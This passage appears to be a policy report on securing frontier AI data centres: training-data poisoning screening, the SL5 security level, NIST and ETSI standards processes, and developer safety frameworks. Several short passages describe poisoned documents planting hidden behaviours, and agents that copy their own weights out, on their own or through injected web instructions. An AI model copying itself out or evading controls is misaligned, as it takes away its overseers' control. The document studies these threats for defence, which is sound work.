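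Developers set their own detection thresholds, with stricter ones for riskier material. If the software screens a billion documents and wrongly flags one in a thousand, people would have a million harmless documents to check. At one minute each, that would take eight full-time employees about a year. This is a good reason to accept checks on only a sample, which the draft does if the sample is large enough to show how well the software works.

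The required human review covers only material that the software has flagged or couldn't process. A poisoned document that the software misses can therefore enter the training set without anyone reading it. A standard could also require people to review a random sample of the data that passed. This would catch some obvious failures, but a reviewer may see nothing wrong with a document designed to plant a hidden behaviour.

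The draft requires developers to keep examples of detected attacks and record which version of the software screened each set of data. They can then rescan old data when detection improves. If a rescan finds a poisoned document, the developer can delete it, but the model may already have learned from it. The safest remedy would be to go back to a checkpoint from before the document entered training, which could mean repeating weeks of work. Until screening improves, the limits on what a model can do and send out have to work even if someone has poisoned it.

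## Can the strictest level be reached, and what would it cost?

SL5, the top level of RAND's scale, includes measures such as shielded rooms, constant escorts and air-gapped networks. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. The AI developer Anthropic (2026) quoted that judgment when it rewrote its safety policy. Several groups have since published plans for reaching SL5, which differ mainly in how much ordinary work a developer could still do.

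### Preparing early and switching on later

The SL5 Task Force began in March 2025 and wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. A developer would do the slow work first, such as building secure rooms and getting security features into future chips, while its research went on as usual. If it later decided it needed SL5, it would impose the full restrictions within six months. The Institute for Security and Technology, the non-profit that hosts the group, estimates in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that this last step would take three to six months.

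Even this schedule may be too slow for a developer close to automating its research, which is the main case Thiergart and colleagues have in mind. They cite OpenAI, which expects to have automated researchers by 2028. A developer that gained the option at the end of 2028 and used it immediately might not have SL5 until the middle of 2029. The institute thinks that, on the present course, AI will probably be able to automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

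Late activation also can't recover a stolen copy of the model. If the developer waits until it finds that a finished model is dangerous, it has already trained the model, saved checkpoints and perhaps served customers under weaker security. The option is therefore most useful before a training run starts, when the developer has the least evidence about what the model will be able to do.

### A site that only runs finished models

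RAND avoided part of this difficulty in its August 2026 design for secure inference data centres, which would run trained models but not train them. The design divides the site into strictly separated partitions and connects parts of the system with data diodes, links that physically carry data in only one direction. A partition that receives requests through a diode can't send anything back the same way, so answers need a separate exit, which engineers can make narrow and monitor closely.

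Engineers formally verify the rules for passing data between partitions, meaning they prove mathematically that the rules meet their specification. Unlike testing, which tries a limited number of cases, a proof covers every case the specification describes, but it doesn't rule out mistakes in the specification itself. An outward-facing diode would let out weights as well as answers, so such a site would still need something like the SL5 draft's cap on outbound data.

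RAND says that builders could start today with proven technologies. It also recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so its judgment is about the components, not a working site. The sites would have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

Slides by a RAND researcher and a security consultant, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), illustrate how engineers arrive at such limits. Comer and Young started from the losses an owner can't accept, then removed every process and feature the site could do without. They chose a site that runs intermittently, tolerates delays, has no networking, accepts few physical deliveries and needs hardly any staff on the premises. Users might have to wait for answers, and the model couldn't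 search the web. Because the software would be fixed, newly discovered flaws would also be slow to repair.

Comer and Young think adding controls to general-purpose computers has limited benefit. If they are right, this is a problem for the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, which adds controls to a network where people and AI models still do varied research. Thiergart and colleagues can't remove as many features, because training and experiments need them.

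RAND's claims of 2024 and 2026 are therefore compatible. A site that does one job with fixed software may be able to reach SL5 even if a working AI laboratory can't. But a secure inference site protects the weights only after they arrive, and a state that had already copied them during training would have no reason to attack it.

### A national sprint and its price

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, a co-author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a two- to three-year government programme that would eventually cover more than finished models. The White House would lead it, working with the defence, energy and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. The programme would include research, for example on cheaper ways to verify software and on chips that resist physical attack. The agencies would also adapt staff screening to AI companies, and teams from the National Security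 Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them.

For buildings, Nevo proposes a feasibility study, then small pilot sites for inference, and only then full-scale SL5 facilities. The government would own these and run them through public-private partnerships, much as it runs the Energy Department's national laboratories. Nevo estimates that full-scale construction would cost tens of billions of dollars.

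| Plan | What the site could do | Time | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL5 Task Force | Train models and use them internally | Option by 2028 or 2029, then up to six months | No price for the controls |
| RAND's inference design | Run finished models | Technology available now, but no opening date | No price in RAND's summary |
| Nevo's sprint | Inference at pilot sites, full-scale AI work later | Two to three years for the programme, with no date for full-scale sites | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites |

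Nevo's figure is a rough order of magnitude, and he doesn't separate the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary data centre of the same size. A developer would have to pay for chips, power and cooling anyway, so the extra cost of SL5 could be a small part of the total or most of it. Money may not be the main obstacle for the largest companies, since Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single funding round. A developer would also lose a lot of research by working under these rules, but no public estimate of that loss seems to exist.

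### Can anything in daily use be kept from a determined state?

Sceptics argue that no file in daily use can be protected from a state that makes stealing it a top priority. People have to maintain the machines, software has to read the weights, and the model's answers have to leave the system. A state with thousands of skilled people and several years needs to exploit only one of these routes. Some of the experts RAND consulted in 2024 held a similar view. Sceptics also predict that companies will reject the most painful measures, adopt something weaker and still call it SL5.

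The draft SL5 overlay by Thiergart and colleagues supports part of this case, because it leaves open whether private vetting, data screening and encrypted long-distance links can withstand an attack by a state. If any of the three failed, an attacker would have a route into the network or the training process. The supply chain is another weakness, and *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that moving it to the United States would take years. In *Security* (2025), a talk he gave as co-leader of the Task Force, Thiergart agreed that there is no time to move the supply chain and called for other controls to compensate.

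However, RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly" stop most top-priority operations, not all of them, so the sceptics are partly attacking a claim it doesn't make. A developer could reach SL5 and still have its weights stolen. For example, a site with an 80% chance of defeating each such operation has only about a one-in-three chance of defeating all five if it faces five independent ones.

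That would be a poor guarantee for a model whose theft would be catastrophic, but it could still be worth paying for. Thiergart argued that strong security would at least make attacks much more expensive, and a theft that takes three years instead of three weeks does less harm if the model is out of date by then. The sceptics' argument is strongest against anyone who would build a more dangerous model assuming nobody can steal it.

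There is more agreement about current security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It adds that closing the gaps would take substantial investment, although a coordinated effort could bring some improvements fairly quickly. Gekker and colleagues call protecting model weights from such attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

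### The price in working time

The change researchers would notice most is the delay. If each new script that touches the weights took a day to approve, a researcher who normally tries five versions of an experiment in an afternoon would need a working week to do the same.

Training may also have to fit in one place, since the only alternative Thiergart and colleagues suggest is exchanging drives between sites once a day. A run that exchanges gradients every ten seconds does so 8,640 times a day, so daily deliveries would require a different training method. If nobody finds one, a developer would need enough power and chips at a single site for an SL5 run, and couldn't combine several medium-sized data centres.

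Rules borrowed from government would also disrupt staff. Thiergart said in 2025 that US security clearances take too long for the industry, that the loss of productivity from dividing up information the way governments usually do would be "prohibitive", and that engineers don't want to move to remote data centres. The later draft allows secure offices in cities, but they depend on the long-distance links. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add restrictions on remote work at the highest levels for protecting research ideas.

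Customers might lose access altogether. Thiergart listed whether a developer could continue to offer inference at SL5 as an unsolved question. Losing customer access would matter less if the company earned most of its value from internal research, as the Task Force expects, but the delays would then slow its most valuable work. AI systems doing research inside the closed network could make up for some of the lost speed, provided they are good enough and the developer can trust them.

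### Why one company may not go first

Suppose one of two otherwise equal developers has a three-month lead, and SL5 would slow research by 20%. If only the leader adopts SL5, the lead disappears after 15 months. Nobody knows how large the real slowdown would be, but even a much smaller one could worry a company whose investors and customers compare models every few weeks.

Nevo adds that a company bears only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state planted a backdoor to use in wartime, the company's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. So companies left alone would spend less on security than is good for everyone else.

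Anthropic reported that it had put its current safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that stricter ones might be impossible without collective action. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly at SL4 for the whole industry, but the company doesn't promise to follow that recommendation alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their protection, the least careful would set the pace of AI development.

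Even Anthropic's recommendation to the industry is for SL4, including for models that could automate AI research. The Task Force considers SL5 appropriate in that situation, so a company could follow Anthropic's advice in full and still be one level short.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the research group GovAI, accept that the collective action problem is real. They worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and argue that Anthropic should push harder for regulation if it believes its own reasoning. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks a company should try very hard to do at least what it says everyone should have to do. That is a fair demand when the burden is modest, but it doesn't answer the objection when the burden would leave the company unable to compete.

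### What could change the calculation?

A shared standard would slow every competitor by a similar amount, so nobody would lose their place by complying. The SL5 overlay and RAND's SL3 standard are possible texts, and NIST (2026) scheduled talks on both in the same session of a July workshop. But under a voluntary standard, no company could be sure that its rivals were complying. Anthropic promises to match its competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay development if necessary, when it has strong evidence that every competitor with highly capable models has contained the catastrophic risks. Outsiders can hardly verify security at this level, so Anthropic may never have that evidence. A legal requirement with inspections would work better, but it wouldn't bind developers abroad. A country that imposed one might or might not gain, depending on whether its foreign rivals rely more on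 theft or on their own research.

Public funding would help with buildings and with technology that every developer can use, but it wouldn't give researchers back the time they lose. Thiergart suggested rewards that come closer to making up for that loss, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations for companies that reach a given security level. A developer that works more slowly but gets more computing power might keep up. The government would first need a reliable way to check the level, or it would be rewarding companies for unverified claims.

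Government customers could pay for SL5. Defence and emergency agencies may accept a slow, restricted service, and Nevo wants the pilot sites to handle sensitive work for them. Using these sites would protect the government's questions and make it harder to tamper with the model it relies on. It would do little against theft if the developer also served the same weights to the public from ordinary data centres, because a thief would target those instead. To prevent theft, the developer would have to keep every copy of the weights at a few highly secure sites. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes this arrangement for monitoring AI use under a treaty.

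Introducing the levels in phases would spread the cost over time. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, addressed to chief information security officers, recommends starting with air-gap preparations that hardly affect developers' work. A company could install extra network cables without using them yet or, with its staff's consent, record which websites they need, to find out what an air gap would break. Most companies could also begin with SL3, which RAND thinks takes six to 12 months to reach. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes requirements that become stricter as AI becomes more capable, with help from intelligence and security agencies at SL4 and SL5.

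This is probably the most practical of the four replies, but someone has to decide when the next phase begins. Anthropic found its own capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, and couldn't always tell whether a model had passed one. According to Williams and Freund, another reason Anthropic changed its policy was that a company has an incentive not to declare that it has crossed a threshold with expensive consequences. Fixed dates, or limits based on the computing power used in a training run, would be harder to dispute, but they would sometimes require expensive protection for a model that didn't need it.

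## How do governments and official standards bodies write these standards?

A government can't require stricter security from a fixed date until someone has written down what developers must do. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended "new technical standards for high-security AI data centers". The main public result so far is SP 800-239, the draft threat analysis by Guo and Tomlinson. It is groundwork for guidelines that NIST has not yet written.

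### From the Action Plan to a draft

The AI Action Plan's recommendation puts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST in charge. They are supposed to work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research centres. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates private US standards organisations, quotes the recommendation in *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan also calls for military and intelligence data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. RAND's SL5 is meant to withstand roughly the same attackers.

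At NIST, the work went to the Information Technology Laboratory, which publishes the agency's security guidelines, and to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Commerce Secretary renamed and restructured it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). Its tasks include running unclassified evaluations of AI models and serving as the industry's main contact in government. In 2026 it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ExecutiveGov attributes the change to an executive order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications.

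SP 800-239 is narrower than the recommendation that led to it. It lists one author from each of the two NIST teams and none from the defence or intelligence agencies. NIST wrote it under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), and NIST guidelines issued under that law don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree. SP 800-239 therefore mostly doesn't apply to the military and intelligence sites that the Action Plan calls for protecting against the strongest attackers. The defence and intelligence agencies may be writing their own requirements for these sites, but they haven't published any.

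Guo and Tomlinson leave the rest of the site, including the building, cooling, suppliers and staff, to a "correlative initiative". They do not say who runs it or when it will publish anything. They list insiders and suppliers as threats, but their chapter on solutions has no section on vetting employees or inspecting deliveries.

### What happens to a comment

Anyone could comment on SP 800-239 by email or post during the 60 days that ended on 25 September. Commenters didn't need to be American, join an organisation or pay a fee.

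The rules may still discourage companies from submitting some of the most useful evidence. NIST warns that all comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act. A developer that described how an intruder got past a control in its cluster could inform other attackers. The act lets agencies withhold trade secrets, but a cautious lawyer might advise the company to keep its comments general.

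NIST also asks commenters to disclose patents that people would need to use to follow the final text. It can then ask the patent's owner to promise to license it on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with or without payment. Otherwise a company could persuade NIST to recommend technology the company had patented, and later charge every data centre for using it.

Companies and trade associations have the strongest reasons to take part. In *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, the law firm Wiley Rein advises companies to make sure the draft gives them "adequate flexibility" and observes that it places more of the burden on operators than on customers or model owners. When NIST consulted on an earlier document about generative AI in 2024, its published list of submitters included Amazon, the American Bankers Association and the AI safety group Apollo Research, as well as individuals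 and at least one anonymous commenter.

NIST's staff decide what to change in response to comments. Commenters don't vote, so the staff can accept a point from one engineer and reject one that 50 companies support. They can then publish a second draft or go straight to a final version.

A comment's likely influence is sometimes visible. In March 2026, organisations answered a NIST request for information about securing AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic and Microsoft both said that the existing definitions of a security incident, in FISMA and in NIST's incident-response guide SP 800-61, don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists this among several proposals for shared definitions and tools. Seven months later, NIST helped to publish a separate definition for such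 events, though it might have reached the same conclusion without the two companies' comments.

NIST doesn't appear to have published a revised SP 800-239 since the comment period closed. For comparison, NIST released a draft of its security overlay for scientific supercomputers on 1 May 2025, extended the comment deadline by a month, and published the final version on 4 May 2026. If SP 800-239 moves at the same pace, its final version would appear around the end of July 2027.

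That would still be only the analysis. For supercomputers, NIST published the analysis in 2024 and the finished overlay two years later. With a similar gap, the security guidelines for AI data centres would come out in 2029. NIST may move faster this time because it plans to reuse the supercomputer overlay. Even so, developers who want to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 would have to start building without the guidelines.

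The supercomputer overlay has authors from national laboratories, the Defense Department, NASA and universities, many of which run supercomputers. SP 800-239, by contrast, has no author from a company that operates AI data centres, although private companies run most of the large ones. Comments are therefore an important way for NIST to learn which recommendations would fail in practice.

### NIST's parallel projects

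Operators can find NIST's advice on AI security in several other documents. NIST writes them separately, though some draw on the same workshops.

| Document | What it is for | Who works on it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-239 | Threats to the computing environment of an AI data centre | NIST's laboratory and CAISI | Draft, July 2026 |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Priorities for an organisation's whole security programme | NIST and MITRE, with a large outside community | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
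| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS, IR 8605 series) | Specific controls for different uses of AI | NIST, with feedback from workshops and an online channel | Outline of the first overlay, January 2026; all volumes due in 2027 |
| Incident practices | AI agents that break their limits during training or testing | NIST, NSA and CISA | Published 16 October 2026 |

Work on the Cyber AI Profile started before the Action Plan. NIST released a concept paper in February 2025, held a workshop in April and met with a community of interested people over the summer. That community had more than 6,500 members, according to ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025). The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), has only nine named authors,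 two from NIST and seven from MITRE, a non-profit company that runs research centres for the US government.

The profile takes the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and ranks each from 1 to 3 for three purposes: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* notes that the profile deliberately leaves "AI" undefined because the field is changing. This makes it useful to both a bank with a chatbot and a model developer, but it can't be very specific about either. NIST discussed the comments in working sessions in spring 2026 and planned a fuller public draft for later that year.

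The profile helps an organisation choose its priorities, and COSAiS is then supposed to supply the controls. NIST (2026) plans an introductory volume and four overlays, covering predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. NIST starts from a taxonomy of attacks on AI and matches each attack with controls in SP 800-53. It then identifies the controls an organisation should already have under the moderate baseline, and adapts the selected controls to a particular use.

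The outline for predictive AI shows what this adaptation may look like. It covers two uses, predicting when machines will need maintenance and screening job applicants. The 11 example controls include SC-7(10), the control against exfiltration that also underlies the SL5 draft's tests of outbound limits. NIST proposes to add explanation to all 11 and fill in a blank in one, but doesn't change the wording of any requirement. The list is incomplete, and NIST has invited proposals for new controls. But if the later volumes follow the same pattern, they will mostly help organisations interpret existing controls and will add few stricter ones.

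The volume for AI developers, IR 8605C, is likely to matter most for protecting model weights, but it is fourth in the planned order of release. NIST originally hoped to publish the first draft overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, but by January it had moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. It plans to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources".

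None of the five volumes is specifically about data centres. An operator that also trains models might eventually combine the developer overlay with guidelines based on SP 800-239. NIST intends its AI overlays to work together, but the operator would have to resolve any differences between them and the data-centre guidelines, such as different assumptions about the baseline. The profile wouldn't resolve these differences because it ranks outcomes and doesn't specify controls.

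### Five months from workshop to publication

The incident practices were developed more quickly. The Action Plan also asked NIST to include AI in the government's standards for incident response, and Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, reminded participants of this at a workshop on 14 May. More than 400 people from government, industry, universities and other organisations attended. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the ten practices on 16 October.

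The agencies may have moved quickly partly because they consulted fewer people on the text. ExecutiveGov reports that members of Task Group 8 of NIST's AI consortium gave feedback. The group works on the capabilities, monitoring and containment of AI agents. The agencies don't seem to have released a draft for public comment. That is understandable for voluntary advice on an urgent problem, but outsiders had less chance to find omissions before publication.

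The practices define an "SI control incident" as an agent's uninstructed breach of its operator's rules or security measures. The AI system is the source of the incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. "Uninstructed" also means that no attacker told the agent to act. An agent that copies its weights to another server on its own initiative has caused a control incident, but one that does so because of malicious instructions hidden in a web page has not, according to National Law Review. A security team may not know which has happened until it has finished investigating, so it needs a response that works for both.

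Some of the practices deal directly with infrastructure. Operators should limit agents to approved network destinations, route that traffic through a monitored gateway, and watch for channels through which an agent could copy model weights. After an incident, they should keep the weights, checkpoints and logs needed to investigate it. Since those checkpoints are worth stealing too, a data centre standard should apply the same access rules to this evidence as to the main weight store.

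In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that the agencies wrote their guidance for AI developers and not for the outside organisations that the developers' agents might attack. His job gives him a commercial interest in wider guidance. His criticism is fair on preparation, since a hospital or bank would learn little from the guidance about how to detect somebody else's agent. But under the practices, developers should notify third parties whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with those parties' responders.

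MeriTalk reported that NIST's planned update of SP 800-61 would have one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This approach would let organizations use a quickly produced document first while NIST takes longer to revise the main guide.

### From a British code to a European standard

NIST decides for itself what its guidelines contain. Formal standards bodies leave the decision to their members, which may be companies, public agencies or national organisations. The British government used one of these bodies to turn its own advice into an international text.

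In May 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology asked for views on a draft code of practice for AI cyber security. It worked with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and published the final code in January 2025. The code has 13 voluntary principles. One is that developers and operators should secure their infrastructure, and another is that they should identify, track and protect their assets, including models.

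The government had said it would take the code to ETSI. ETSI published a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, in April 2025, and later an implementation guide. The text then became a European Standard, EN 304 223, which ETSI announced in January 2026. The technical specification came 11 months after the British draft, and the European Standard about 20 months after it. The process was fast partly because ETSI's members started with a nearly complete text that one government had already consulted on.

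ETSI also offers two levels of approval. The committee that writes a technical specification can approve it itself, but a European Standard must go through a public enquiry and then a vote of national standards organisations, in which larger countries' votes count for more. British officials could therefore publish the specification first and seek wider approval afterwards.

### How ETSI wrote TS 104 033

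The same ETSI committee, Securing Artificial Intelligence, produced the specification for AI computing platforms. ETSI formed the committee in 2023 from an industry group that had worked on the subject since 2019.

A new project normally needs the support of at least four members before an ETSI committee takes it on. One participant, called the rapporteur, edits the draft, and the others propose changes in writing and discuss them at meetings. The committee tries to reach consensus, meaning that nobody maintains a serious objection, even if some members dislike the result. If that fails, it can vote. Companies with a larger turnover get more votes, and a proposal needs 71% of the votes cast to pass.

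The committee's chair, Scott Cadzow, said TS 104 033 builds on an earlier ETSI framework for the security of AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. ETSI's industry group published that framework in 2023 as a report, without binding requirements. ETSI took about three more years to produce a specification that an assessor could use.

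Consensus may help explain why ETSI recommends, but doesn't require, some strong protections for weights, such as decryption tied to a particular accelerator. A company whose products lack a feature has a reason to oppose requiring it ("shall") but may accept recommending it ("should"). ETSI doesn't publish an account of each compromise, so this is only a plausible explanation. Another plausible explanation is that the specification covers many kinds of platform, some of which don't need the strictest measures.

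Companies, government departments and universities, including those outside Europe, can join ETSI for a fee. Finished specifications are free to download, but outsiders have less chance to influence a draft than they do at NIST. A small security research group might find it easier to email comments to NIST than to join an ETSI committee and attend its meetings for two years.

### Who votes at CEN, CENELEC and ISO

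CEN and CENELEC are the other two official European standards organisations. Their members are national standards bodies and electrotechnical committees, such as Germany's DIN and DKE. Each member gathers experts from companies, agencies and universities to agree on a national position. A joint CEN-CENELEC committee, JTC 21, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act, including one on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity standard is for AI systems that the law treats as high-risk, such as some hiring software, so it isn't designed for the buildings where companies train AI models.

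CENELEC's separate EN 50600 series covers power, cooling, cabling and physical security for data centres in general. The international series ISO/IEC 22237 was developed from it. Neither was written for AI training, but both cover parts of a site that SP 800-239 leaves out.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) develop information technology standards through a joint committee. Its subcommittee SC 27 maintains ISO/IEC 27001 and has drafted ISO/IEC 27090, which gives guidance on security threats to AI systems. SC 42 writes general AI standards, and SC 39 covers data centres. A standard for AI infrastructure would overlap with the work of all three, so its supporters would first have to agree on where to develop it.

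Each country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. ANSI casts the vote for the United States, and the British Standards Institution does so for the United Kingdom. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. If 30 countries vote, eight can block a draft even when the other 22 support it. A government that wants a strict standard has to persuade countries with different industries and security concerns.

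This process usually takes about three years, but it gives companies a single standard they can use in many countries. Governments that helped write the standard also have less reason to create a competing one.

### Secret threats and open committees

The routes differ most in how easily their authors can use secret intelligence.

| Route | Time in known or typical cases | Who takes part and who decides | Technical detail | Access to secret threat information |
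|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST guideline | About a year from draft to final for the supercomputer overlay | Anyone comments; NIST decides | High in overlays, lower in profiles | Possible through other agencies, but the text is public |
| Joint US agency practices | Five months from workshop to publication | Selected groups advise; the agencies decide | Moderate | Direct, through the NSA |
| ETSI specification | 11 months from a British draft, or about three years from an earlier framework | Members write and approve it | Moderate to high | Only what members choose to share |
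| European Standard | About 20 months for EN 304 223 | Experts write it; national bodies vote | Varies | Only what participants choose to share |
| ISO/IEC standard | Usually about three years | Experts write it; each country votes | Often general | Only what participants choose to share |

Suppose an intelligence agency knows that a rival state can get into a certain type of management controller. It can't explain this to an ETSI committee, whose members include companies from many countries, among them China's Huawei. It could propose isolating all management controllers without giving the real reason, but other members might reject the cost if they saw no evidence of a threat. Because ETSI works by consensus, a few doubtful companies could delay or weaken the requirement.

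An American agency could make the same proposal to NIST privately. NIST could include it without a vote, but its public explanation would still have to leave out the secret, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the measure is necessary. This matters most at SL4 and SL5, where RAND's experts disagreed. One compromise is to publish the requirement and let a few cleared experts from industry see the evidence behind it. The Action Plan's list of leaders would make that possible, but SP 800-239 doesn't describe such an arrangement.

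### Can the text keep up with the hardware?

A common objection to consensus standards is that AI hardware changes too quickly. NVIDIA aims to release new data centre accelerators every year, so a standard that takes three years to write may describe machines that large developers are already replacing. Guo and Tomlinson concede that organisations often adopt AI hardware and software faster than anyone can develop security protocols.

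NIST keeps its general guidance separate from the parts that need frequent updates. It describes its risk management process as "technology neutral", meaning that organisations can apply it to any type of system. When a new technology arrives, NIST can write or update one overlay without revising its catalogue of general controls. It also plans to publish the finished AI overlays as data that software can read, which should make updates easier to adopt.

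That answer works for a control such as two-person approval, which means much the same on any generation of chip. It is less convincing for the overlays themselves. The supercomputer overlay took a year to go from draft to final version, and the first AI overlay missed its original date. Their source material also changes. COSAiS relies on the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, but on 9 November NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition that concentrates on attacks on AI agents, with comments open until 18 December. Unless NIST checks the overlays against the new edition before finishing them in 2027, they will be out of date when they appear.

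NIST's work also comes too late to change today's chips, because Guo and Tomlinson analyse equipment that operators already use. To influence future accelerators, a standards body would have to state what the hardware must achieve, such as keeping memory isolated from a compromised host, and let the manufacturer work out how.

Walls, doors and backup power change much more slowly, so a three-year process is less of a problem for them, and an international standard could save companies from designing to different rules in each country. NIST's quicker documents are better suited to model gateways, agents and the software that runs on accelerators. If the work were divided this way, somebody would still have to make the parts fit together, and no public body has yet taken responsibility for the whole site.

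## How do companies and non-profit groups write them?

The SL5 Task Force has come closer than any public body to writing one standard for a whole AI site, from the chips to the staff. It is part of a non-profit, the Institute for Security and Technology, and can't require anyone to follow the standard. Many of its advisers work for companies that would have to pay to meet it.

### Inside the SL5 Task Force

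Lisa Thiergart leads the Task Force with Philip Reiner, the institute's chief executive. They started it in March 2025, and that May Thiergart said it had around 40 people. By March 2026 the technical track alone had 100 members, including security engineers from AI developers, government specialists and companies that rent out data centre space. A separate executive track advises on direction. Its members include security leaders from AI companies, chip suppliers, data centre operators and government representatives.

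The technical members work in five groups, which cover machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel. None covers buildings, although physical security is one of the five parts of the draft's architecture. This may help explain why the building rules borrow so much from ICD 705, the US rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence.

According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the Task Force first brings the participants together, then maps the ways an attacker could get in, compares the best current security with what SL5 needs, and builds prototypes to close the gaps. The published draft mostly reflects the comparison step. Prototypes could help answer questions that workshops can't, such as whether ordinary research is still practical on accelerators that run only approved sequences of operations. The institute also plans to propose joint research with agencies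 such as DARPA, which funds advanced research for the US military.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, which many high-security organisations already use, so they didn't have to draft hundreds of ordinary controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, which is outside the Task Force, recommended the same format, so it wasn't just convenient for the companies involved.

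However, the format leaves version 0.1 incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues say SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, but they leave the detailed mapping to later versions. A company that wanted to comply today would have to work out much of the list of controls itself.

Starting with measures that take years to prepare makes early agreement easier. A company can reserve space for a shielded room without slowing its researchers, and put off the argument about how they will work inside it. But some urgent matters have to wait. For example, Thiergart and colleagues regard an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for misaligned models.

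The draft's acknowledgments list 19 people. Four work at Anthropic, including Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer. The others include Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief; Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's former security chief; and Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency. No one is listed as a current employee of Google or of a company that makes AI accelerators, but the list was unfinished and includes only people who agreed to be named.

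Thiergart and colleagues warn that the people on the list don't necessarily endorse the text. Stuckey's name therefore shows that OpenAI's head of security contributed, but not that OpenAI would put its models on an air-gapped network.

### What the industry bodies cover

Four industry bodies have published work relevant to AI infrastructure, but none appears to have produced an equivalent of the SL5 draft. Most of their work covers either one layer of the system or general good practice.

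The Open Compute Project focuses most on hardware. Under its S.A.F.E. programme, launched in 2023, a manufacturer hires an approved outside reviewer to examine a device's firmware. The reviewer publishes a short signed report that lists unresolved flaws and includes a digital fingerprint of the version examined. A buyer can compare this fingerprint with that of the firmware on the delivered device. This saves each customer from having to demand and check the source code, but the report doesn't cover new firmware versions, which have different fingerprints.

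The project has also published specifications for Caliptra, a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together. Because the design is open, outsiders can look for flaws in it, but they still have to trust that the factory built the chip as designed.

The Coalition for Secure AI, which technology companies formed in 2024, works more on software. It has published guidance on signing models so that a server can check whether anyone has altered the weights since the developer signed them. Signing doesn't stop a thief from copying and running the model.

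The Cloud Security Alliance has the broadest list, the AI Controls Matrix, which extends an earlier set of controls for cloud services to AI. The July 2026 version has 247 control objectives, four more than the previous version, grouped into 18 domains and matched to other standards and laws (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). It also assigns responsibility for each control, which is useful when a developer rents its data centre from another company.

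The total is close to the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 set, but RAND chose its controls to stop particular attackers from stealing weights. The alliance's objectives cover AI services in general, so a company could meet most of them without knowing which attackers could still steal its weights.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its 2024 brief on foundational security practices mainly applies established cybersecurity methods to AI developers. Members have also agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. This may help them fix flaws sooner, but it doesn't produce a written standard that outsiders could use to judge a data centre.

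### What the developers promise

Leading developers also write their own safety frameworks, which link a model's abilities to the protection it should receive. These frameworks are more specific than most industry documents about when security should improve, but less specific about the data centre. Each company can rewrite its own framework.

| Framework | Attackers or security level | What calls for stronger security |
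|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Keeps at least its current "ASL-3" protections, aimed mainly at non-state attackers | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons, or automation of AI research |
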